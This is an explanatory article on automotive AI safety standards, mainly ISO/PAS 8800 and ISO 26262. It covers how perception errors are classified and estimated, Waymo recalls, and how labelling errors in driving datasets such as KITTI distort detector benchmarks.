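Suppose the animal is a wild boar, and the detector has to report large animals as well as people. The team collected the training images mostly by day, when boar seldom leave the woods. This root cause left the dataset without any boar, which ISO/PAS 8800 treats as a dataset insufficiency. As a result, the detector can't reliably recognise boar, which is a functional insufficiency. This has no effect until the triggering condition occurs, when a boar walks onto the road at dusk. The detector then leaves the boar off its list or reports it as a dog, and this output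 insufficiency is the AI error. The car may drive on, or it may brake too late because it predicts the movement of a dog.

A detector can miss the same animal because of a different root cause. If the requirements mentioned deer and dogs but not boar, the people who labelled the images had no class for boar and would have left them unmarked. Training would penalise the detector for reporting a boar, because anything outside the labelled boxes is treated as background. Collecting more images could make the detector worse at detecting boar until somebody changed the requirements and the labelling instructions. If the dataset contained plenty of correctly labelled boar and the detector still missed them, engineers would examine the model's design. The model might shrink each image so much that a dark animal 60 metres away covers only a few pixels.

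Developers can't remove every insufficiency, so, as Hawkins explains, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires them to record the known ones and the parts of the input space where they occur. They must also report any safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle can then compensate, for example by adding a thermal camera to detect boar at dusk, or by removing forest roads at night from the operational design domain.

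Nolte and colleagues caution against attributing too much of this to AI. Nobody can foresee every situation on a public road, and an engineer writing rules for recognising animals could forget boar just as easily as one choosing training data. In their view, problems specific to AI include dataset flaws such as poor labels, an unbalanced mix of classes and gaps in coverage. An AI error would therefore stem from a general engineering problem if the requirements omitted boar, and from a problem specific to learned components if only the training images did.

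Not every AI error matters for safety. Hawkins restates a requirement about the risk from a component's "contributing AI errors", which implies that other AI errors don't contribute to the risk. For example, reporting a boar as a deer might not contribute if the car brakes the same way for both.

### The revision under way

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, fourteen months after publishing it. ISO had planned to split the document into two further publicly available specifications, but is now preparing full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts of a new series. *Part 2* will contain general requirements for every kind of AI and every application, and later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO registered both projects in its work programme on 7 October 2026, so drafting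 has barely begun.

The description of the standard's scope has changed between versions. An ISO abstract for the 2024 draft referred to "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour", which mirrors the division between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The text published that December listed output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The scope of the new series is undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle "due to AI errors", with no list of their sources.

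The definition of AI error will therefore help determine what the series covers. If Part 1 keeps the broad meaning, the coverage will stay much the same. If it restricts the term to errors that arise from learning, the series will exclude the swapped coordinates and the flipped bit, and only ISO 26262 will cover them. A restricted definition would fit the name better, but engineers would have to find the cause of a wrong output before they knew which standard applied.

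### True, specified or theoretically correct

ISO 26262 measures an error against the true, specified or theoretically correct value. The choice between the three rarely matters for conventional code. In the example of the program that swapped a man's coordinates, all three gave the same position for him. But the three values can differ when the component is learned.

The true value for the detector's list is what is actually on the road, but testers have to use a substitute, usually labels that people have drawn.

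The specified value is harder to identify. A requirement to find 97% of pedestrians applies to a large set of images and does not determine which pedestrians the detector should list in any one of them. A detector with a measured rate of 98% shows no discrepancy with that requirement, but this doesn't establish whether a particular omission is an error. The labelling rules come closer to specifying individual outputs, because they determine the desired answer for each training image.

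ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that other engineers have already analysed the hazards and turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, so even the target error rate may be missing. Specifications of learned components also tend to be incomplete for a more basic reason. Developers generally train a model because they cannot write down the correct output for every image, and by ISO's definition, human knowledge does not completely define an AI model.

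"Theoretically correct" could mean the result of carrying out the model's calculation exactly. In that sense, the detector's score of 0.31 for the man in the poncho was correct, since f_w yields that value for that image. The phrase could also mean the best answer that anyone could give from the same image. In that sense, the detector made an error if a person looking at the image would have noticed the man, but not if a parked van had hidden him completely.

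The table below uses the exact calculation. Three of its cases draw on Hawkins, whose worked example is a road sign detector. One of his labelling rules requires the box to contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it. He also describes how developers found too few images of signs that warn of specific kinds of wildlife, and merged these signs into one class.

| Output | True state of the road | Specification | Exact calculation |
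|---|---|---|---|
| The detector leaves out the man in the poncho but finds 98% of pedestrians overall | Error | Permitted by the 97% requirement | Correct |
| A particle strike lowers the threshold to 0.125, and the detector lists the man in the poncho | Correct | Detection correct, threshold wrong | Error |
| The detector reports "wildlife" for a sign that warns of deer | Correct but vague | Correct | Correct |
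| The detector draws a box twice as wide as the sign | Error | Correct under the labelling rule | Correct |
| The detector draws a box around only the visible half of a sign | Correct for the visible part | Error | Correct |

The first case can also arise with stop signs. Hawkins requires his detector to find a nearby stop sign in 95% of video frames, so it is allowed to miss the sign in some frames. The car has to deal with a miss even when the specification permits it, which is a good reason to judge individual outputs by the true state of the road.

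The second case shows a weakness in that approach. If the particle had flipped the digit just before the one in the earlier example, the threshold would have fallen to 0.125, and the detector would have found the man, whose score was 0.31. The list would have correctly included him, but only because the memory was corrupted. A tester who compared only that list with the road would have missed the fault, even though the lower threshold would soon make the car brake for plastic bags.

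When the rare signs are merged into one class, the detector's output follows the labels but defeats the purpose of a requirement. The developers had to collect equal numbers of images for each sign so that the model could also learn the rare ones. Merging the rare signs evened out the numbers, but the detector can no longer learn to tell them apart. This may be harmless if the car slows down for all such warnings. The oversized box complies with the labelling rule as written, because the rule sets no upper limit on size, but the rule's purpose was presumably to record the sign's position accurately. Hawkins has staff check a random sample of boxes, and they would probably reject one that was twice as wide as it should be, using a standard that is not in the written rule.

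Investigators can use these disagreements to find the cause of a wrong output. They can first run the recorded image through the released software on a computer known to work. If the result changes, something went wrong in the execution, as with the flipped bit. If it stays the same, they can check the code against its written requirements, which would expose the swapped coordinates. If the code passes, the remaining possible causes are the model and the requirements.

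This procedure is complicated by the fact that computers in cars often use coarser arithmetic than those used to train the model. Rounding alone could turn a score of 0.503 into 0.498 and remove a pedestrian from the list, even if the chip has no defect. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify such differences between the two environments and assess their effect on safety. Whether the lost pedestrian is an AI error again depends on the reference. The output differs from the model's exact calculation and from the true state of the road, but it would meet a specification that permits both the rounding and a few misses. Part 1 could avoid some of these disputes by requiring engineers to name the reference whenever they report an AI error.

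## Is an insufficiency a fault under another name?

ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "AI error" whatever the cause, but developers must still follow different rules for insufficiencies and faults. Separate rules make sense only if an insufficiency differs from a fault, and engineers disagree about whether it does. Some regard a detector that can't recognise a man in a poncho as a defective part like any other, with the defect in its training. Others reserve the word "fault" for something that has gone wrong, and don't think this applies to a detector that performs as well as its developers said it would.

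### The case for "fault"

Two years before ISO published its first rules on functional insufficiencies, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* whether machine learning creates faults and failures that conventional software does not have. They found that some apparent examples are ordinary software faults. If a connection in a neural network changes at random while the car is driving, for instance, the fault is in the software that runs the network. Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as a badly chosen network topology (the way the network's parts connect), a flawed learning algorithm or a flawed training set.

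However, Salay and colleagues argued that the effects of these faults are familiar. Such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, meaning that the component gives incorrect outputs for some inputs. Most software failures take that form. An engineer analysing what happens when the braking module receives an empty list doesn't need to know whether the fault came from a programmer or a training set. Salay and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262's existing failure analysis applies to learned components, although they recommended new tools for finding the faults.

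On this view, the shortage of ponchos in the training images is a fault, the missed man is a failure, and engineers need no further terms. The wording of ISO 26262 gives this some support. The standard covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour", and Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that its definition of that term includes unintended behaviour as well as failures. Emergency braking that does not respond to a man with a wheelbarrow is unintended behaviour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes the same point in a footnote, and adds that engineers outside the car industry treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety.

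The weak point in the argument is the word "raise". A fault can raise an error rate only above the level the component would have without the fault. For conventional code, that level is usually zero. Once a programmer corrects the swapped coordinates, the detector reports every night-time position in the right order. A learned component's error rate seldom reaches zero, and Salay and colleagues themselves say that engineers must assume the component will fail periodically.

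Suppose developers add ten thousand images of ponchos to the training set, and the share of missed pedestrians falls from 2% to 1.8%. They can attribute the difference to the old training set. But the remaining 1.8% must also have a cause, and if every gap in the images is a fault, every training set is faulty, because no finite set covers everything. Engineers then couldn't use the term "fault" to decide which learned components to reject, because it would apply to all of them.

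### The case for a separate term

ISO treats functional insufficiencies separately because they need different measures. When a tester discovers the swapped coordinates, a programmer corrects the line and the tester repeats the test. ISO 26262 relies on resolving every error that engineers identify, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls this approach unsuitable for perception. Its example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. No current system can do this every time. Engineers can keep improving the system, but intensive testing will always reveal another case that violates the requirement.

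Retraining a model is also less predictable than correcting a line of code. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different model even on the same data, and that changing the training set may greatly change the model's structure. A new version of the detector might find the man in the poncho but miss a cyclist the old version found. The developers would have to repeat all their tests and decide whether the improvement justified the new misses.

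Salay and colleagues also provide evidence for ISO's side. ISO 26262 specifies 75 software development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual components, and the researchers checked which of them suit machine learning. Testing with boundary values works without modification, because the tester needs only the inputs and outputs. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step, needs adapting for a neural network. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. Engineers therefore can't prevent failures in learned components the same way they do in conventional ones, though the failures themselves may be alike.

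An insufficiency could still be a fault even if it needs different measures. Random hardware faults and programming mistakes also need different measures from each other, and ISO 26262 calls both faults. ISO could likewise have added limited technical capability as a third kind of fault.

A better reason for the separate term is that it distinguishes problems developers must fix from those they may knowingly leave in a product. A developer who knows about the swapped coordinates has to correct them before release. A developer of a pedestrian detector knows that it will miss some people, and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If both problems were classed as systematic faults, a strict rule for such faults would prevent anyone from releasing a detector, and a lenient rule would let a programmer excuse the swapped coordinates because few people cross the road at night.

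### The cost of two frameworks

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper gives mainly practical reasons against having two sets of rules. Engineers spend time keeping the two sets of documents consistent, duplicate some work, and may leave gaps where each team thinks the other is responsible.

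The division causes little trouble when a driver supervises the car. For a lane-keeping system, engineers can follow ISO 26262 to build a simple limit on steering force, which prevents violent swerves without needing to understand the road. The driver can correct gentler drifts, so engineers can follow ISO 21448 to set an acceptable rate for them, such as one in 1,000 hours, and confirm it with test drives. If nobody is watching the road, the same perception components must be both highly accurate and almost free of faults, and engineers end up analysing them under both standards.

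BMW's framework therefore has a single hazard analysis, which does not depend on causes. It also has a single safety concept, because the same design can protect against several causes. In a simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar are each used to detect pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. The other two channels can outvote one that has a software bug or one that is bad at recognising pedestrians in ponchos.

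The example also shows how engineers can estimate the effect of insufficiencies. Suppose that in 1,000 representative encounters the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. After an allowance for the limited data, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the vote misses a pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

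To support the same estimate by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure.

This calculation resembles the fault trees engineers use to combine the failure rates of hardware parts. But the framework leaves bugs to the qualitative measures in ISO 26262, because the field has no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Engineers using the framework therefore consider faults and insufficiencies together when they analyze what the car might do wrong and how to protect people from it, but separately when they must show that each is rare enough. This is a smaller change than abolishing the distinction, and probably more useful.

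### Judging behaviour instead of causes

Koopman and Widen think the definition of safety needs to change. They cite driverless taxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency services in at least 55 reported incidents by August 2023. In many such cases, the car had stopped as designed because it could not handle a situation safely, so "malfunctioning" describes its behavior poorly. ISO 26262's definition of harm is also too narrow, because it covers only injury to people, and nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone.

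They propose that a system is acceptably safe if it meets all its safety constraints and a structured argument backed by evidence demonstrates this. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of the system. For example, one constraint might limit total deaths, and another might forbid the car to roll through stop signs, even if doing so reduced rear-end collisions.

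For the pedestrian detector, a constraint could limit the share of people it misses in any weather the car is allowed to drive in. A detector that missed too many people in heavy rain would break the constraint whether the cause was a bug, a damaged chip or a lack of rainy training images. Engineers could then agree that the car was unsafe without first agreeing on whether it had a fault.

The cause still matters under the proposal, because somebody has to repair the car, and new training images won't correct a bug. Koopman and Widen also accept that ISO 26262 may keep more restrictive definitions, provided that these don't stop developers from using the broader ones.

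### Are these errors random or systematic?

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) would count an AI system's errors toward the numerical limit that engineers otherwise apply only to random hardware failures. They use the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, which run from 1 to 4. At level 1, a safety function may fail at most 10% of the times it has to act.

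In their example, they allot half of this budget, 0.05, to hardware failures and half to the algorithm. They split the algorithm's share equally between dangerous misclassifications and the risk that the developers misjudged the model's parameters because training data was limited, with 0.025 for each. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians would fit within this budget. At level 4 the whole budget is 0.0001, and the same detector's miss rate would be 200 times that.

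A shared budget lets engineers compare the benefit of a better chip with that of a better model. But Braband and Schäbe worked out only a toy case, a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number, and they admit that even this led to complex mathematics.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the general idea, arguing that software failures are systematic and that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does not help engineers find design flaws. The objection has some force for the pedestrian detector, because developers cannot tell from a 2% miss rate that ponchos are causing the misses.

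Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how the same errors can be systematic and still have a probability. A trained model that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. However, nobody controls which images the camera will record. If P(x) is the probability of the image x, and 1_f(x) is 1 when the model f gets that image wrong and 0 when it gets it right, the probability of an error is

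P(error) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · P(x)

All the chance in this formula comes from P(x), and none of it comes from the model.

The formula also applies to the swapped coordinates, whose error probability is the share of images that were taken at night and show a pedestrian. But engineers who know about this mistake can describe every input it affects and correct the mistake for all of them at once. The images that a learned detector gets wrong are scattered among countless others, and nobody can list them. The detector's error probability therefore stays above zero, and engineers need to know how large it is.

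Braband and Schäbe's budget also doesn't show that a detector's errors, like the swapped coordinates, recur in every car and every backup computer with the same software. A second image doesn't help much either if it is nearly the same as the first. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. It takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in enough of them. The safety target allows the component to fail with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. Assuming that the images are independent, Pai calculates that the detector may miss a sign in at most 12.4% of images. If six detections are needed to confirm a sign, for example, a system with that miss rate and 12 independent images would fail to confirm about two signs in 10,000.

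Images taken a fraction of a second apart are not independent, however. If a shadow hides the sign from the detector in one image, it probably does so in the next. In an extreme case, the detector might miss 12.4% of signs in all 12 images and find the rest every time. Its miss rate per image would be within the limit, but it would miss 620 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai acknowledges the problem and assumes independence only to derive the requirements. Engineers then have to verify the component with realistic sequences of images.

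### How the error rate depends on conditions

Because the randomness comes from the inputs, an error rate means little unless we know where the inputs come from. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. This means it misses at most one person in a million in the environment where its operators expect to use it.

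Engineers can't calculate Pai's sum image by image, but they can group the images by condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rain, little wind, night". They estimate the probability of failure in each situation and weight it by how often the situation occurs. In its simplest form, for conditions c, the calculation is

P(error) = Σ_c P(c) · P(error | c)

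where P(error | c) is the probability of an error when condition c holds. Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians in heavy rain at night and 0.5% in all other conditions. The table compares its performance in a dry region and a wet one, assuming that cars meet pedestrians equally often in all conditions.

| | Dry region | Wet region |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy night rain as a share of driving | 2% | 10% |
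| Contribution of heavy night rain | 0.02 × 8% = 0.16% | 0.10 × 8% = 0.80% |
| Contribution of other conditions | 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.49% | 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.45% |
| Overall miss rate | 0.65% | 1.25% |

The overall rate almost doubles although the detector has not changed. If the requirement were to miss no more than 1% of pedestrians, the detector would meet it in the dry region and violate it in the wet one. A company could therefore introduce a performance insufficiency just by operating the same cars in another city. A hardware part can also fail more often in a harsher climate, but that is because the climate damages the part, whereas rain does not change the detector's weights.

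The division into conditions also explains why engineers can reasonably disagree about the word "random". If they divide the conditions so finely that each contains a single image, every P(error | c) becomes 0 or 1 and the formula becomes Pai's. A miss in "heavy night rain" looks random only because the description leaves out most of what determines the result, such as the poncho.

A single average also understates the risk when engineers combine components. Suppose the car has a second, differently designed detector with the same two miss rates, and that within each condition the two detectors err independently. An engineer who squares the dry region's average of 0.65% would expect both to miss the same pedestrian in about 0.004% of cases. The correct figure is 0.02 × (8%)² + 0.98 × (0.5%)², or about 0.015%, 3.6 times as high. Both detectors miss more pedestrians in the same weather, so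 their misses coincide more often than the averages suggest. BMW's three sensors would have the same problem if, for example, spray from lorries affected all of them.

Engineers also have the least data about rare conditions. In a representative test with 5,000 pedestrians in the dry region, only about 100 would appear in heavy night rain. Herd and colleagues account for this by attaching an uncertainty to each estimate, typically 2/(n + 2) for n observations of success or failure. The uncertainty would be about 2% for heavy night rain but only 0.04% for all other conditions together. They applied their method to a detector trained on a public set of driving images and report that it revealed gaps in the data and situations in which the detector performed poorly, both of which a single overall rate concealed.

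### What the label changes in a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, takes action when a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. US vehicle law doesn't use "functional insufficiency" or ISO's definition of a fault to decide whether a manufacturer has to act. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA regards a behaviour, a design flaw or another issue as a safety defect if it can link the issue to a pattern of losses. They mention a recall of a driving automation system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. NHTSA treated this behaviour as a defect even though the developers intended it.

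Waymo recalled 3,791 driverless taxis in 2026 because they might slow down for a flooded road without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. This fits engineers' description of a systematic fault, which every copy of the software shares, even though the defect has no effect on a dry road. But Waymo first responded by tightening the restrictions on where and in what weather the cars could drive, a measure ISO recommends for insufficiencies.

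An earlier Waymo recall, over school buses, is harder to classify. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a student was still crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

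*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation of the violations. The company had designed its software to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could classify the car as a possible obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. Waymo said the sensors that detect people and other road users were working fully throughout.

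Engineers could classify this defect in several ways. If the specification never stated that the duty to wait outranks the duty to keep out of the way, the defect was an insufficiency of specification. If the specification did state this but the program didn't follow it, the defect was a systematic fault. If the rules were adequate but the software was unreliable at determining whether the car was blocking a bus, the defect was a performance insufficiency. Waymo's explanation is compatible with all three, and the company had to remedy the defect in any case.

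The classification does affect how to judge a fix. A programmer can correct a rule that the code applies in the wrong order and confirm the correction with a few well-chosen tests. If the software wrongly identifies which vehicles are in the way, the mistake may differ at every junction, and Waymo would need evidence from a wide range of encounters with buses to confirm a fix.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, before it announced the recall that December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

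Even if the update made each encounter safer, most incidents could have happened after it, because the recalled software was in use for only about three months before Waymo replaced it, and almost a year then passed before the inquiry began. To tell whether the update worked, NHTSA would have to compare how often the cars passed stopped buses with how many stopped buses they met. It also intends to determine what caused the later incidents. If the cause is a mistake in the new code, another correction may be enough. If the software still misjudges some kinds of encounter, Waymo will have to find out which kinds, and may have to keep its cars off school bus routes until it does.

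## How is the correct output of a classifier or detector established?

Calculating that a detector misses 0.65% of pedestrians requires knowing how many pedestrians the test images contain. Developers therefore prepare a reference answer, called the ground truth, for each image and score the detector against it. Hawkins explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for every test case for an AI component. Errors in the reference answers can cause a good component to fail or a bad one to pass.

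### Examples instead of a specification

For conventional code, the correct output usually comes from a document, such as the specification that put the column before the row. No document lists which combinations of the roughly 6.2 million numbers in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour image show a pedestrian, so developers rely on labelled examples. The correct output for a labelled image is its label, and for a new image it is presumably the label a careful person would give.

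Examples don't fully define the correct output. If every pedestrian in the training images is upright, the images don't establish whether a man who has fallen over in the road counts as one. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend, which is often vague and unstated, and what they explicitly specify. They trace it to three causes. Autonomous systems work in surroundings that nobody can describe completely and that keep changing, for example when new kinds of city transport appear. The systems are complex, and some continue to change in use. They also take over decisions that used to depend on human judgement, which engineers didn't have to specify when a person was driving.

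With machine learning, designers no longer have to write the rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because designers now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour is what they wanted. They describe a detector that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the object a 26% probability of being a human and 67% of being a road sign. With a threshold of 0.5, a tester who scores each frame separately would record the first output as correct and the second as wrong. The designers surely also wanted nearly identical frames to produce nearly identical outputs, but labels for single images don't include that requirement.

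Designers can narrow the gap by restricting where and when the car drives, for instance to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, or to parts of a city they have mapped in detail. The examples then have fewer situations to cover, though the car becomes less useful. On even a short stretch of road, somebody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian and where the box around one should end.

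### How people make the reference answers

Developers write such decisions down in a labelling guide. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of lidar scans from three vehicles and a roadside unit, comes with the guide that its annotators used. They had to draw one box around a pedestrian and a stroller together, include a car's side mirrors in its box but not its aerial, leave any vehicles a truck was carrying out of the truck's box, and ignore reflections. Someone else could reasonably have chosen different rules, and a detector trained under those rules would score lower on this dataset for outputs that its own developers consider correct.

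The guide also contradicts itself. One rule is not to label unclear objects, while another is to use an "unsure" category, which is missing from the guide's list. The dataset's published definitions count electric bikes as bicycles and mopeds as motorcycles, but the guide puts electric bikes with motorcycles and mopeds with Segways. A detector that reports an electric bike as a bicycle is right under the published definitions but wrong under the guide. This conflict may not affect scores on the dataset's benchmark, which uses only three broad classes (vehicles, bikes and pedestrians), but it would matter to anyone who trained a detector on the finer ones.

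Even with a consistent guide, people label the same object differently. Hawkins warns that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and its members' habits diverge. One remedy is to ask several people and combine their answers. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) did this for pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street images. The study replaced the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with two easier ones, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. Eleven people answered each question, and eleven more answered when the first group disagreed strongly. Multiplying the share of annotators who saw a human by the share who saw someone walking, running or standing gave a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

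Suppose that 10 of 11 annotators recognise the man in the poncho as human. Eight of the 11 describe pushing a wheelbarrow as "walking", and the other three choose "other activity". His soft label is 10/11 × 8/11, or about 0.66. The researchers turned soft labels into definite ones at a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.8, so he would count as a pedestrian only at 0.5. The annotators disagree mostly about the word "walking", not about whether a person is in the road, so an engineer would be wrong to read 0.66 as a one-in-three chance that nobody was there.

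Careful labelling is also slow. The full procedure took almost four minutes of human work per box, not counting the removal of duplicates. Asking 11 people the single question "Is this a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds per box but introduced several hundred errors compared with the thorough labels. The researchers concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

How a question is presented can also influence annotators. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of showing annotators a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, annotators who saw a suggested class chose it about 17 percentage points more often than annotators who saw no suggestion. A statistical correction reduced the difference to about 7 points. The researchers found little or no such bias for the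 driving dataset KITTI, perhaps because cars are harder to confuse with other objects than bowls are with cups.

Developers rely on lidar to establish the positions of objects in three dimensions. An annotator or a program fits a box to the points that the laser measured on an object. A typical rotating lidar takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but datasets usually give all the boxes in a scan the same timestamp. A car on a motorway travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the laser hits the car 30 milliseconds after the timestamp, a box that fits the points perfectly is 0.9 metres from where the car was at the timestamp.

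In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in one of their own. To correct it, they estimated each object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn from several scans. They then shifted the lidar points to where they would have been at the official time, and searched for boxes that fitted the shifted points and formed a path a real vehicle could drive. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. The effect on benchmark scores was larger than the typical improvement of a new detection method over the previous best. The corrected boxes are also estimates, but unlike the originals, they agree with both the lidar data and the physics of driving.

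A similar problem arose in *Mixed Signals*, where several lidars recorded the same fast vehicle in slightly different places. Annotators were instructed to fit the box to the roadside unit's points and ignore the rest. This rule makes the labels consistent with one another, but the vehicle's position at the official time is still unknown.

### Matching a detection to a label

Two people who outline the same pedestrian almost never draw identical boxes, so testers accept a detection if its box is close enough to the label. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

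IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

Suppose the label around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 12 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 28 × 100 = 2,800 pixels and together cover 5,200, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.54. At a threshold of 0.5, the box counts as a correct detection. At 0.7, it counts as two mistakes, a false positive and a missed pedestrian, because neither the box nor the label has a match. The scoring method that COCO introduced averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the detector's box would pass only the lowest.

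Researchers sometimes use two tolerances in a single study. On KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues compared detections with the original labels at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and with their own new labels at 0.1, where an approximate match was enough. A detection that overlaps both the old and the new label by 0.3 is wrong in the first comparison and correct in the second.

Overlap is also a poor substitute for distance. Hawkins starts from a requirement that the detector place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, but the developers score the trained model by IoU. They therefore have to calculate distances from the video images to justify the threshold they choose. A distant pedestrian might be 0.6 metres wide and cover only 8 pixels of the image's width. A box 3 pixels too far to one side is then about 22 centimetres off, and its IoU of 0.45 fails the usual threshold. If a 12-metre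 lorry is crossing the road ahead, a box 2 metres too far along its path has an IoU of 0.71 and passes, although it is about nine times as far out of place.

### How often the labels are wrong

The 2025 study of KITTI covered 1,497 images, in which the original annotators had labelled 896 pedestrians. The table shows how many more pedestrians Penquitt and colleagues found that did not overlap any original pedestrian label. KITTI's makers had marked some areas as "don't care" to show that they contained unlabelled objects.

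| Minimum height of the person | Whole image, soft label ≥ 0.5 | Whole image, soft label ≥ 0.8 | Outside "don't care" areas, ≥ 0.5 | Outside "don't care" areas, ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 683 | 272 | 341 | 121 |
| 25 pixels | 454 | 218 | 228 | 97 |
| 40 pixels | 157 | 83 | 91 | 42 |

The original labels therefore omit between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending only on who counts as a pedestrian worth labelling, since all the figures come from the same images and the same annotators' answers. The reported finding that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate covers only people at least 25 pixels high, outside the "don't care" areas, with a soft label of at least 0.8. Without any of these restrictions, the share is 49%. The lower figure is the fairer criticism of KITTI, because its makers never claimed to have labelled everybody, but the higher one is more relevant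 if the car has to detect everyone in view.

The new labels are much more complete. From a random sample of 200 images, the researchers estimated that the labels omit about 0.5% of pedestrians.

Penquitt and colleagues (2026) extended the work to all the object classes in KITTI and to three other collections: Cityscapes, which also contains street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs. Annotators marked every possible object with a point in three rounds. Two annotators then handled the box for each point, and at least 11 chose the object's class. Experts then searched several hundred images from each collection for objects still missing.

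| Collection | Missing labels, all objects | Missing labels, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | Objects still missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The first two columns give percentages of the number of original labels, and the last gives a percentage of all the objects the experts could see. KITTI has by far the most missing labels in the first column, but almost all of them disappear when the researchers exclude small and ambiguous objects. The last column shows that even 11 annotators per object do not produce a complete list, because they vote only on objects that someone has already marked.

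Labels with the wrong class were much rarer, at under 1% in every collection except KITTI, where they made up 2.6%. The extra work didn't measurably reduce them either. When experts checked a sample of KITTI's labels, they judged 3.4% of the original classes and 3.5% of the new ones to be wrong, each with a margin of error of more than two percentage points.

The researchers then tested six detectors against both sets of labels using average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are false and how well its boxes fit. A version of the detector RT-DETR trained on KITTI's original labels scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever objects a user names and had no special training on KITTI, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones, moving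 from fourth place to first. The researchers describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits the results for COCO and Pascal VOC better than those for KITTI.

The detectors trained on KITTI seem to have become biased towards its original labels, learning which objects KITTI's annotators leave out as well as what cars and pedestrians look like. Whether this version of RT-DETR is a good detector then depends on whether its users want it to report those objects, which can't be determined from the training data.

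Some of Grounding DINO's apparent mistakes were actually mistakes in the labels. The researchers took its high-confidence detections that had no match in the original labels. By their more lenient definition, 57% of these supposed false positives on KITTI and 28% on Cityscapes were label errors. Training Grounding DINO to stop producing the detections that revealed label errors would have made it worse.

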